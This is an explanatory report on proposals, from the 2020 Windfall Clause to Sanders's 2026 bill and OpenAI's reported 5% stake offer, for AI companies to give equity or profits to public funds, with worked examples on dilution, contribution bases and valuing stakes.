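# Fixed contributions of equity or profits by AI companies to public funds in exchange for regulatory concessions

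## The proposals and who has made them

A fixed contribution is a payment set in advance as a percentage of a company's equity, profits or revenue. Since 2020, researchers, AI companies and politicians have proposed that the developers of the most advanced AI systems pay fixed contributions into a public fund, a pool of assets that a government holds on behalf of its citizens. The usual reason is that if AI makes a few companies enormously valuable while taking work away from other people, those who own no shares may see little of the gain. In 2026, President Donald Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, each supported some version of the idea, though their versions differ greatly.

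The published proposals contain almost nothing about what the companies would get in return, so most of what people believe about an exchange is inference. Some investors and reporters suspect that a company offering shares to the government hopes for a regulatory concession, meaning favourable legal treatment such as a licence, a lighter rule, a faster approval or protection from other rules.

### Basic terms

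Equity is ownership of a company, divided into shares. Someone with 5% of the ordinary shares owns 5% of what the company is worth, receives 5% of any dividend and casts 5% of the votes. Revenue is the money that customers pay the company over a period, and profit is what remains of it after costs. A company can have valuable equity and high revenue but no profit. According to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Elon Musk's company xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. A 5% levy would have raised $160 million if applied to that revenue and nothing if applied to profit. A 5% shareholding would probably have brought in no cash that year either, but it would have given the public a claim on whatever the company earned later. The value of a percentage contribution therefore depends on the contribution base, which is the quantity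 to which the percentage applies.

A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a state owns. Norway and Alaska built theirs from oil money. According to the findings in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the bill that Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, there are more than 100 such funds in 67 countries. The findings also cite the Alaska Permanent Fund's yearly dividend to each resident, which was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Sovereign wealth funds normally buy assets with money the state already has. Britain did much the same in 2026, when it launched a £500 million venture fund for domestic AI start-ups. In most of the proposals for AI companies, the public would instead receive shares from the companies without paying for them.

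Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Lawmakers often define them more precisely by the amount of computation used to train a model. Sanders's bill sets the threshold for AI models at 10²⁵ operations, which the Treasury would adjust every year as training methods improve.

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. A company that offers one model across the United States may have to follow different safety or disclosure rules in different states. If Congress passed a single standard and barred the states from adding to it, the company would have one set of rules to follow. That would be worth a lot to a frontier developer, but a president cannot grant it alone. Preemption requires an act of Congress or, within limits, action by an agency under such an act.

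### Early proposals, 2020 to 2025

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published the Windfall Clause in 2020. AI developers could sign it voluntarily, and would then be legally bound to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became extremely large. The share would rise with the size of the profits relative to the world economy. O'Keefe and his colleagues wanted companies to commit early, before any of them knew whether it would earn such profits, because a promise costs little when the chance of having to keep it looks small. The money was to benefit humanity broadly, and a national treasury was not the obvious recipient. No government was a party to the clause, so none would owe the signatories anything in return.

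In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an American Equity Fund that would pay a yearly distribution to every adult citizen. Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes the central provision, under which companies above a certain valuation would pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their market value in shares. Altman also proposed a 2.5% tax on the value of privately held land, payable in dollars. AI was his reason for the plan, but the company tax would be compulsory for large companies in general, and they would receive no concession in return.

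Because the contribution recurs every year, the public's stake could grow well beyond the annual rate. If a company gave the public new shares each year equal to 2.5% of its total shares after the issue, and the public never sold any, the public would own 2.5% of the company after one year, about 4.9% after two and about 22% after ten (1 − 0.975¹⁰).

In September 2025 Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed an AI Horizon Fund, into which large AI companies would pay to support retraining and infrastructure. A month later Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025), a collection of nine kinds of policy idea. These included national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI, in the group meant for fast-moving scenarios with dramatic job losses. Anthropic stated that the ideas did not necessarily represent its own positions. Sanders's bill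 nevertheless counts Anthropic among the industry leaders who support such a fund and states that the company "has proposed" one, using a phrase from the collection.

### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

On 6 April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026), OpenAI released a policy paper whose recommendations included a Public Wealth Fund. The fund would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, including people with no money in financial markets. It would hold diversified, long-term assets in both AI companies and other firms that adopt AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens.

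The paper gives no percentage or contribution base. In the passage Gardels quotes, policymakers and AI companies should together "determine how to best seed the Fund", which leaves open whether the companies would pay at all and how much would come from taxpayers. On the page that presents the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers grants for research on them. By 9 June the company had received more than 400 responses. The April paper therefore commits OpenAI to very little beyond the principle of public ownership, and it is considerably vaguer than what the company's chief executive had written five years before.

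Altman was more active in private. By then he had been pressing the idea of a public stake on administration officials for about a year, and in the first week of June he went to Capitol Hill to meet Sanders and the leaders of both parties.

### June 2026: the president and the senator

Sanders announced his plan on 2 June 2026, together with an essay in the *New York Times*. He proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, attacked the plan on 5 June, writing that nationalisation "will accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward".

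Hours later, Trump told reporters aboard Air Force One that there was "something very interesting" in public stakes. In remarks that Axios' *Trump* printed the next day, he said that under such an arrangement AI "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". He expected Americans to like AI better if they profited from it. Asked about the overlap with a democratic socialist, he said the two were not that far apart on economics.

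Several outlets took Trump's remarks as an endorsement. Lichtenberg wrote that Trump had said the government might take direct stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and had in effect accepted the premise of Sanders's plan. In the quoted remarks, Trump said "We'll look into that" and "We're talking about it", without giving a percentage, vehicle or legal route, so it seems safest to read them as a sign of interest. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) describes what Trump was discussing as voluntary stakes, whereas Sanders wanted a tax, and this was the main difference between them. People in the industry who liked the idea were also talking of stakes between 1% and 5%, much smaller than Sanders proposed, though 2% of a company worth $3 trillion would still be $60 billion.

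Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, relayed reports from CNBC and the news site NOTUS that OpenAI would donate equity, possibly to fund dividends for households.

Sanders introduced his bill, S. 4825, on 18 June. Covered companies would pay the tax in newly issued shares, leaving the government with half of each company's equity, along with votes and seats on the board. The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or large AI models, a broader group than the public debate about OpenAI and Anthropic suggests. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to split them, and the tax would then fall on the AI part.

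*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, gives an estimate that depends heavily on that breadth. If half of the covered businesses is worth $7 trillion, they are worth about $14 trillion in total. OpenAI's latest valuation at the time was $852 billion, so half of it would be about $426 billion, or roughly 6% of the fund. Most of the fund would therefore have to come from other companies, presumably including chipmakers and data centre owners. The office's figure of more than $1,000 a year for each person in the country comes from a 5% annual payout on the $7 trillion, which is $350 billion.

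Sanders's bill offers the companies no concession. He argues that AI rests on the collective knowledge of humanity, so the public would be receiving a return on something it already owns. He also wants the voting rights attached to the shares to let the public slow the technology down. A company covered by the bill would lose half its equity and face more federal control.

### The 5% offer

On 2 July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the report, *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, Altman proposed that every leading American AI developer contribute 5% of its equity to a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund. At the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round, its 5% would be worth about $42.6 billion.

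This is the closest any company has come to a fixed contribution of a stated size, and the 5% figure is at the top of the range that people in the industry had been discussing in June. A single transfer of 5% is small compared with Sam Altman's own 2021 plan, the American Equity Fund, whose tax would have raised roughly as much in two years and then continued.

The offer was also tentative. The *Financial Times* relied on two people familiar with the talks. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* describes the talks as still "conceptual" after more than a year and adds that the plan might need an act of Congress. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* quotes a person familiar with the matter who called the talks "very preliminary". The *FT* (2026) wrote that it was "not clear if the other labs would be willing" to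 hand over a similar stake.

No report of the offer names a concession that OpenAI would have received in return. The *FT* wrote that the company was seeking to "clear political obstacles" and that a stake could help secure good relations with the administration. The circumstances made people suspicious. On 2 June Trump had signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release. When the *FT* report appeared, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, and it had delayed one of them, GPT-5.6, only days before. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to win favour.

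No one has produced a document or a named witness linking the shares to the release of a particular model, so the link is at present an inference. The suspicion is reasonable, but the timing is weaker evidence than it seems. Altman had been promoting a public stake for a year before the delay, so the delay cannot have given him the idea, though it may have made him keener or more willing to propose a specific figure.

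### Anthropic's position

Anthropic has kept more distance. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported on 7 June that the company was "sitting it out". From what has been reported, that fairly describes its role in the talks about stakes, but it understates what Anthropic published the same month.

Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) sorts policies by how badly AI disrupts employment. For roughly normal conditions, with unemployment around 5%, it proposes expanding Trump accounts, the investment accounts that American children now receive at birth, to all working-age adults. It also proposes allowing the accounts, which can now hold only index funds, to be funded "with equity in AI companies". Anthropic favors acting before any disruption is visible because the accounts grow by compounding, so money added late is worth much less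 when people need it. The proposal comes close to one form of OpenAI's offer, since Axios mentions Trump accounts as a possible place to put the shares.

Sovereign wealth funds appear only in the most extreme of the three scenarios, in which unemployment exceeds historical peaks. The framework lists them as candidates alongside universal basic income and several new taxes, but Anthropic writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that scenario. The framework gives no percentage for any contribution by Anthropic itself. Anthropic does write that it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share", but this is a statement of attitude that would be hard to hold the company to.

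Anthropic made one firm financial commitment alongside the framework. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it promises $200 million for economic research and $150 million for a fellowship programme, a total of $350 million. These sums are fixed, but they go to programmes that Anthropic itself announced rather than to a public fund. On the same page, Anthropic argues that voluntary action cannot replace a government response that holds all companies to one standard. It also introduces a companion proposal under which the government could block or deter dangerous deployments of AI. Anthropic was therefore publicly asking for more regulation of frontier developers that month.

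### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Who would pay | Percentage | Contribution base | Voluntary or compulsory | Stated concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause (2020) | AI developers that sign | Rises with the size of the profits | Profits | Voluntary to sign, binding afterwards | None |
| American Equity Fund (2021) | Companies above a certain valuation; landowners | 2.5% a year | Market value, paid in shares; land value, paid in dollars | Compulsory | None |
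| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund (April 2026) | Left open | None given | Left open | Left open | None |
| Trump's remarks (June 2026) | Large AI companies | None given | Equity | Voluntary, according to Axios | None |
| Anthropic's capital accounts (June 2026) | AI companies, as one possible source | None given | Equity | Left open | None |
| Sanders's bill, S. 4825 (June 2026) | Companies with over $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI | 50% | Equity | Compulsory | None |
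| Altman's reported offer (July 2026) | OpenAI and every other leading US developer | 5% | Equity | Voluntary for OpenAI; unclear for the others | None reported |

The entries in the last column look alike but do not all mean the same thing. Sanders in 2026 and Altman in 2021 proposed taxes, which do not need the consent of those who pay them, so neither had a reason to include a concession. Their proposals are useful mainly as contrasts, because they show what a government might try to take without giving anything up. Shareholders do not usually give up tens of billions of dollars for nothing, so a blank entry for a voluntary offer may only mean that nobody has yet said what the concession would be.

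### The position in December 2026

The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, published on 28 August 2026, is the best official account of the state of the proposals at that time. It covers the industry's proposals, S. 4825 and the White House discussions, and notes that no details of those discussions were public as of July. Its examples of existing federal stakes come from minerals, semiconductors and quantum computing, and it lists no transfer of shares by a frontier AI developer.

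Any account of December 2026 has to start with a bill that has not become law and an offer without published terms. It is uncertain whether the private talks moved forward during the autumn. They had gone on for more than a year before a newspaper described them, so a lack of announcements would be weak evidence that they had stalled.

The companies' preparations for selling shares to the public could eventually bring firmer information. OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had submitted a confidential S-1, the registration document for a stock market listing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Outsiders cannot read the confidential draft, but a company that had agreed to give a government 5% of its shares could hardly omit this from the public version, which is meant for prospective investors.

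Sanders's bill has a more definite deadline, because it lapses if it has not passed when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the Congress elected in November 2026. Altman's 5% proposal would also go to the new Congress if it turns out to need a statute and the present Congress does not pass one in its last weeks.

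## What a company would hand over: shares, profits or revenue

Altman's 5% and Sanders's 50% are percentages of equity, while the Windfall Clause takes a percentage of profits. None of the main proposals uses a percentage of revenue, though revenue is the easiest of the three to measure.

### Shares

A fund can get shares from existing owners, who then bear the whole cost, or from the company, which can create new ones. Creating new shares reduces every existing owner's percentage in the same proportion, which is called dilution. The company pays no cash either way, so a contribution in shares does not directly reduce what it can spend on research or computing.

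Suppose a company has N shares and issues x new ones to the fund. The fund then owns x shares out of N + x. To give it the fraction s, the company needs

x / (N + x) = s, and therefore x = N·s / (1 − s).

To give a public fund a 5% stake, a company would issue new shares equal to 5.26% of its existing shares. A company with 1,000 million shares would issue about 52.6 million, because issuing 50 million would give the fund only 4.76% of the new total of 1,050 million. For a 50% stake, the company would issue as many new shares as it already had, doubling the total. Someone who owned 10% of the company beforehand would own 9.5% if the fund received a 5% stake, or 5% if it received a 50% stake.

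The fund's percentage then falls as the company issues more shares to investors and staff. If the total number of shares grows by 20%, a 5% stake falls to 0.05 / 1.2, or 4.17%. An anti-dilution term prevents this by requiring the company to give the fund extra shares whenever it issues shares to others. The fund would receive 5.26 shares for every 100 issued to others, using the same formula. A simpler but weaker protection is to include in N, from the start, all the shares the company has already promised to staff and to holders of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

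The fund's percentage can fall without the fund losing money. Suppose it owns 5% of a company worth $100 billion, a stake worth $5 billion. If the company raises $20 billion by selling new shares at a fair price, the company is then worth $120 billion, and the fund's stake falls to 4.17% but is still worth $5 billion. With an anti-dilution term, the fund would keep 5%, worth $6 billion, and the extra $1 billion would come from the other owners. The term is most clearly justified when the company issues shares for less than they are worth. When the company sells them at full price, the term works more like a 5% charge on new investment.

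A company can also weaken a stake without changing its percentage by giving later investors preferred shares, which have a prior claim on the company's money. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) suggested ranking new investors ahead of the charitable recipients in this way, to keep signatories attractive to investors. This protects new capital at the public's expense, the opposite of an anti-dilution term. A 5% offer with no terms attached could end up with either arrangement.

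Cash reaches the fund only when the company pays a dividend or the fund sells shares. Even very profitable companies may pay small dividends. NVIDIA, which makes the chips that most AI developers use, earned $2.70 a share in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 and set its next quarterly dividend at $0.25. It spends far more on buying back its own shares than on dividends. A fund that never sold would receive none of the buyback money, although its percentage stake would rise as the number of shares fell.

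If a company never makes a profit, its shares may still be worth a great deal for as long as investors expect one. A fund that sold its shares in that period would make money, but if it kept them until the company failed, it would have received no dividends and would own part of a failed company.

### The levy in Sanders's bill

Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that Sanders described his plan as a tax on something "far more valuable" than profits. The U.S. Senate text of the bill sets the tax at the number of shares that would give the government 50% of the company immediately after payment. By the formula above, the company would issue one new share for every existing share.

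The company must pay the tax in shares of every class, in exact proportion to the size of each class. Technology companies often have a founders' class with extra votes, as well as preferred shares for investors. Without this requirement, a company could pay the whole tax in the shares with the weakest rights, leaving the fund with half the equity on paper but few of the votes. A company also cannot reduce the number of shares it owes through buybacks, because the Treasury still counts repurchased shares when calculating that number.

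The bill also protects the fund from dilution. Each time the company issues more shares, it owes a further tax calculated on the new shares alone, so the fund again receives one share for every share that goes to someone else. Employee shares count when the company delivers them, even if it granted them before the tax existed. Shares issued to the fund do not trigger the tax.

Keeping the fund's stake at 50% makes it very expensive for a company to raise capital by issuing shares. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the first levy, with the fund and private owners each holding half. It raises $20 billion from new investors and is then worth $120 billion, of which the fund owns $60 billion. The new investors will want $20 billion of shares for their money, which leaves the earlier private owners with $40 billion, $10 billion less than before. A covered company would therefore have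 a strong reason to borrow instead, since the bill's definition of equity covers stock and partnership interests but not ordinary loans. It would also have a reason to pay staff in cash rather than shares.

The receipts that count towards the bill's $200 million threshold can come from any of four kinds of AI business:

- **AI data centres:** sites used to develop or run AI models at scale. A site above 20 megawatts also counts if its design provides at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses liquid cooling.
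- **AI computing infrastructure:** chips, and products that contain them, such as computers, networking equipment and storage, for use in AI data centres or in training or running models at scale.
- **AI services:** the development, distribution or sale of a model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations.
- **Advanced robotics:** research on, or production of, machines that use AI to do commercial or industrial tasks with at least partial independence from human control.

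These definitions are broad. The computing threshold applies only to the third heading, which covers even a company that only distributes someone else's model. A large liquid-cooled data centre qualifies even if no one runs AI in it. Companies under common control count as one, so splitting a business into subsidiaries would not bring it below $200 million. A mixed group would have 90 days to complete the required split, which creates valuation problems.

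A company with receipts of exactly $200 million owes nothing, but one more dollar would make it owe half its equity. A company near this threshold would have good reason to turn customers away, or to delay a product until the company was large enough for the extra growth to be worth the tax.

Moving abroad would be harder. If a foreign company took over a covered business, the bill would generally treat the buyer as American if the business's old shareholders ended up owning more than half of the buyer. It would do the same if the buyer's managers mainly worked in the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income were there. The main exception is for a buyer with substantial business in its own country.

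The bill is weakest on when the public would be paid. The 5% annual payout must not require a sale of shares. Sanders said the money would come from dividends but acknowledged that many AI firms were not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. Because the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay about $700 billion a year in dividends for it to receive the $350 billion that his office expects. At the pace of its last two quarters, NVIDIA earns about $250 billion a year after tax and pays out roughly a tenth of that. Paying the promised $1,000 a person therefore seems to require either much higher dividends or voluntary sales by the fund. The bill rules out only forced sales, although Roll Call described the fund as unable to sell its stock.

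### Profits and revenue: the example of Anthropic

A share of profits costs the owners nothing in a bad year and more in a good one. Its weakness is that "profit" has several meanings, and the choice of definition can determine whether a company owes anything. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out pay in shares and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations, was 15%.

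| Contribution base | Second quarter of 2026 | 5% contribution | Third quarter of 2026 | 5% contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $580 million | $17 billion | $850 million |
| Adjusted operating profit | About $2.2 billion | About $110 million | About $2.6 billion | About $128 million |
| Operating profit | $974 million | About $49 million | Loss of $567 million | Nothing |

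A contribution based on net profit would also have yielded nothing. The company had a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter, mostly because its convertible notes, which can be exchanged for shares, had risen in value. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion over the first nine months, including a $94 billion accounting charge related to financing agreements. Convertible notes become more valuable when the company does, so a contribution based on net profit could fall to zero because investors valued the company more highly.

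The amount owed also depends on the accounting period. If Anthropic paid 5% of operating profit each quarter, with no refund for losses, it would owe about $49 million for the two quarters, compared with about $20 million if it could deduct one quarter's loss from the other's profit.

A company can also reduce its profit by investing more. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on computing capacity bought under short-term contracts, and it has committed to spend about $895 billion in the future, mostly on computing and infrastructure. This is ordinary business spending, so a rule against it would be hard to write. If competition keeps pushing developers to put everything they earn into the next model, a fund with a claim on profits could wait a very long time to be paid, while shareholders could sell at a gain in the meantime.

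A contribution of 5% of Anthropic's revenue would have raised $850 million immediately, without any dispute over costs. It would also have increased the company's operating loss from $567 million to about $1.4 billion. A company that never became profitable would keep paying with money from investors or lenders until it failed, and the payments might make it fail sooner.

A revenue contribution would take the largest share of profit from low-margin companies. At 5% of revenue, Anthropic would have owed $850 million, about a third of its adjusted operating profit. NVIDIA would have owed $5.8 billion on quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 7% of its operating income. A single industry-wide rate would therefore fall much more heavily on the model developers than on their main chip supplier.

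Developers might pass some of the cost on to customers through higher prices. Anthropic told investors that price cuts and discounts had lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which suggests strong competition. A developer would probably have to absorb most of the contribution if it were the only one paying, but developers could more easily raise prices together if they all paid the same rate. Revenue is harder to reduce on paper than profit, though a company that bundles AI with other products could assign more of the bundle's price to those products.

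### The Windfall Clause's rising rate

The Windfall Clause deals with the uncertainty about profits by charging almost nothing until they are enormous. O'Keefe and his colleagues defined profit as income before income taxes, and their thresholds would rise automatically with world output. The dollar figures below assume world output of about $123.6 trillion in 2026, an International Monetary Fund projection reported in Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*.

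| Annual profit as a share of world output | In 2026 dollars | Rate on profit within the band |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $124 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $124 billion to $1.24 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.24 trillion to $12.4 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.4 trillion | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its band. A company with profits of 2% of world output would owe nothing on the first 0.1%, 1% of the next 0.9% and 20% of the last 1%. That adds up to 0.209% of world output, or about a tenth of its profits. The total rises smoothly, so earning slightly more never leaves a company worse off, whereas it would at the $200 million line in Sanders's bill.

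In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues found only one company, Saudi Aramco, with profits above the first threshold. NVIDIA has since passed it too, earning $125 billion after tax in two quarters. If NVIDIA had signed the clause, it would owe about $1.3 billion for a full year at that pace, or half a percent of its profits. A company would not owe 5% of its total profits until they reached about $1.6 trillion a year. Below that level, a 5% shareholding entitles the public to a larger part of the company's earnings, although the company decides when to pay it out.

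The schedule was only an illustration, and its designers discussed several ways a company might get around it. Moving profits to a subsidiary would fail if the clause counted the whole corporate group. Selling the valuable AI system to a company that had not signed would not help much, because the sale price would count as profit. They also considered basing contributions on market value, which managers cannot easily push down without angering shareholders, but noted that a company might then have to pay in a year without profits. In another version, companies would issue shares to a non-profit body once profits or market value passed a set level.

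### Why promise early

O'Keefe and his colleagues also calculated how little an early promise would cost. They assumed that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. Under the clause, it would owe about $488 billion a year, indefinitely. Discounted at 10% a year, those payments would be worth about $65 billion in 2019 if they were certain, but only $649 million at a 1% chance. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. At a 50% chance, the same promise would cost more than $32 billion, and few boards would sign it. The early date also made the promise easier to defend in court, because American judges assess such decisions by what directors could expect at the time.

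*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter conference version, says the promise should take effect before any firm has "a serious prospect" of such profits. That moment may be passing, as Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of the same period a year earlier. Still, its annualized third-quarter revenue is $68 billion, far below the $124 billion of *profit* at which payments under the clause begin, so signing would probably cost it nothing for some time.

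Waiting may also do less harm than this argument implies. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to an existing mathematical model of a race to build AI powerful enough to transform society. Each firm chooses how much to spend on safety, and spending more slows it down. If the winner has been careless, a disaster may follow, leaving every firm with nothing. Enmity, a number between 0 and 1, measures how bad it is for a firm to lose to a rival, with 1 meaning as bad as a disaster. When the firms know one another's abilities, the winner's safety level equals its lead over the second firm divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

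With a windfall clause, the losers get some benefit from the winner's donations, so losing matters less and the leader can be more careful. If firms pledge a share τ of the prize, and regard money going to the chosen causes as w times as bad as disaster, enmity is multiplied by (1 − τ) / (1 − τw). With a lead of 0.3, enmity of 0.8 and no clause, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5%. If the firms pledge half the prize to causes they mostly like (w = 0.2), enmity falls to 0.44 and the chance rises to 67.5%. The winner gains too, but only because it also values the donations. The half it keeps is worth 0.5 × 0.675, or about 0.34, less than the 0.375 it could expect without a clause. The donated half is worth 80% as much to it, which adds 0.27 and brings its expected payoff to about 0.61.

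In the model, firms therefore have a reason to join late, after everyone can see who is ahead. Bova and colleagues found that a wider range of clauses is often worth joining then than at the beginning. The result depends on firms believing that the race is dangerous and that a disaster would hurt them all equally. A company confident in its own safety would see only the cost of joining, and the case for asking it early still holds.

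Their clause also takes effect only if every competitor signs. This means no firm has to pay while its rivals do not, but it lets any one firm block the arrangement. Altman's reported proposal also named every leading American developer, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would hand over its 5% if the others refused.

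## Putting a value on the stake

The figure of $42.6 billion for 5% of OpenAI is calculated from the company's $852 billion valuation, and nobody has offered that amount for the stake. The valuation is also calculated. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, traces it to February 2026, when the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to buy $30 billion of preferred shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $730 billion. Adding the $122 billion funding round that the company announced in March gives $852 billion.

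Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, cites a Bloomberg report that investors put $11 billion into OpenAI on 6 November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, in a round that could reach $20 billion. At that valuation, 5% of the company is worth $62.5 billion, almost 50% more than in July. Both figures assume that every OpenAI share is worth what the latest investors paid for theirs, which is unlikely.

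### Preferred and common shares

Investors in private companies usually buy preferred shares, while founders and staff usually hold common shares. If the company is sold or closes, the preferred holders have first claim on the proceeds, and the common holders divide what remains.

Suppose a company has 80 million common shares, 5 million of them owned by a public fund. It sells 20 million preferred shares at $10 each, raising $200 million. Its headline valuation is now $1 billion, which is 100 million shares at $10, and the fund owns 5% of the company. If a buyer later takes over the company, the preferred holders can either take $200 million before anyone else is paid or convert to common shares and split the whole price with the other owners in proportion to the shares each holds. They gain by converting if the price is above $1 billion.

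| Sale price of the company | Each preferred share | Each common share | The fund's shares | 5% of the sale price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | $15 | $15 | $75 million | $75 million |
| $500 million | $10 | $3.75 | $18.75 million | $25 million |
| $100 million | $5 | Nothing | Nothing | $5 million |

Suppose everyone expects a sale at either $1.5 billion or $100 million, with equal chances. Ignoring interest, a preferred share is worth the average of $15 and $5, which is the $10 that investors paid. A common share is worth the average of $15 and nothing, or $7.50. The whole company is therefore worth $800 million, although the headline valuation is $1 billion and the investors paid a fair price. The fund's stake is worth $37.5 million instead of $50 million.

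Peterson gives the same warning about the AI companies, citing earlier work by Gornall and Strebulaev. The size of the effect at OpenAI depends on terms that outsiders cannot fully see, since SoftBank's announcement described only its own investment. It may be fairly small, because the $162 billion of funding that OpenAI announced in its rounds of March 2025 and March 2026 is about 13% of its latest valuation. The company would probably have to lose most of its value before the preferred holders' first claim cost the other owners much.

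The value of Altman's 5% still depends on the class of share, and no report specifies which class the government would get. Sanders's bill avoids this problem by requiring shares of every class in proportion. In the example, half of each class would be worth half of the true $800 million value.

The latest price may also be too high because some of the developers' investors supply them with computing. Nvidia and Amazon, for example, took part in OpenAI's March round. These suppliers gain from computing sales as well as from their shares, so they can afford to pay more per share than a public fund, which would earn only from the shares.

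### Limits on resale, small stakes and votes

Existing owners usually agree not to sell their shares for some months after a company lists on a stock exchange, and a gift of shares to a government could come with a longer ban. A private investor who might need cash would pay noticeably less for shares that can't be sold for five years. A public fund that intends to keep its shares forever loses much less from such a ban because its return comes from dividends, which also makes the market price a poor guide to what the fund will receive.

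Even without a ban, a quick sale would be difficult. Anthropic's November listing raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering (IPO) by initial proceeds according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). A fund selling 5% of OpenAI at its latest valuation would need buyers for about three-quarters of that amount. It would probably have to sell in portions over many months or accept a lower price.

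Buyers usually pay less per share for a small stake than for a controlling one because a small shareholder cannot replace the managers or insist on a dividend. Shares with weak or no voting rights tend to be worth a little less still. *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value* (Duprey, 2026) lists Anthropic's two share classes among the reasons investors lost enthusiasm for the company after it went public.

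The fund in Sanders's bill would hold 50% of the votes, giving it more control than a small shareholder has. But the bill lets the fund's directors put aims such as worker welfare and public safety ahead of the company's financial interests. Private investors would probably expect lower profits and pay less for shares, which would also reduce the value of the public's stake. The $7 trillion estimate for the fund leaves out this effect if it uses share prices from before the levy.

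### Before and after a listing

Preferred shares normally convert to common shares when a company goes public, which removes much of the difficulty of valuing different share classes. After the listing, the market price changes by the minute.

Anthropic's IPO is the closest thing yet to a market price for a stake of the size Altman proposed. At $83 a share, the company sold about 980 million of its roughly 18 billion shares, so investors paid $81.3 billion for about 5.4% of it. The 18 billion total is fully diluted, so it includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued. Cirrone and Chu (2026), in *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills*, value the company at $1.3 trillion rather than the usual $1.5 trillion, possibly because they count only existing shares. A 5% stake is worth $65 billion at the lower valuation and $75 billion at the higher one,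 so an agreement to hand over 5% would have to specify which shares count.

The value of 5% of Anthropic has changed a great deal this year:

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Whole company | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, private funding round | Negotiated privately | $965 billion | $48 billion |
| 18 November, offering price | $83 | $1.5 trillion | $75 billion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | About $2.0 trillion | About $101 billion |
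| 24 November | Below $83 | Below $1.5 trillion | Below $75 billion |
| 4 December, close | About $126 | About $2.3 trillion | About $114 billion |

The first trade was 34% above the offering price, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. Duprey found that the company lost nearly $500 billion of market value over its first four sessions. The last row combines two reports. 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%* gives a price of $114.44 on the morning of 4 December, 5.45% below the previous close, so that close was about $121. The shares recovered to end the day up 4.1%, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks*.

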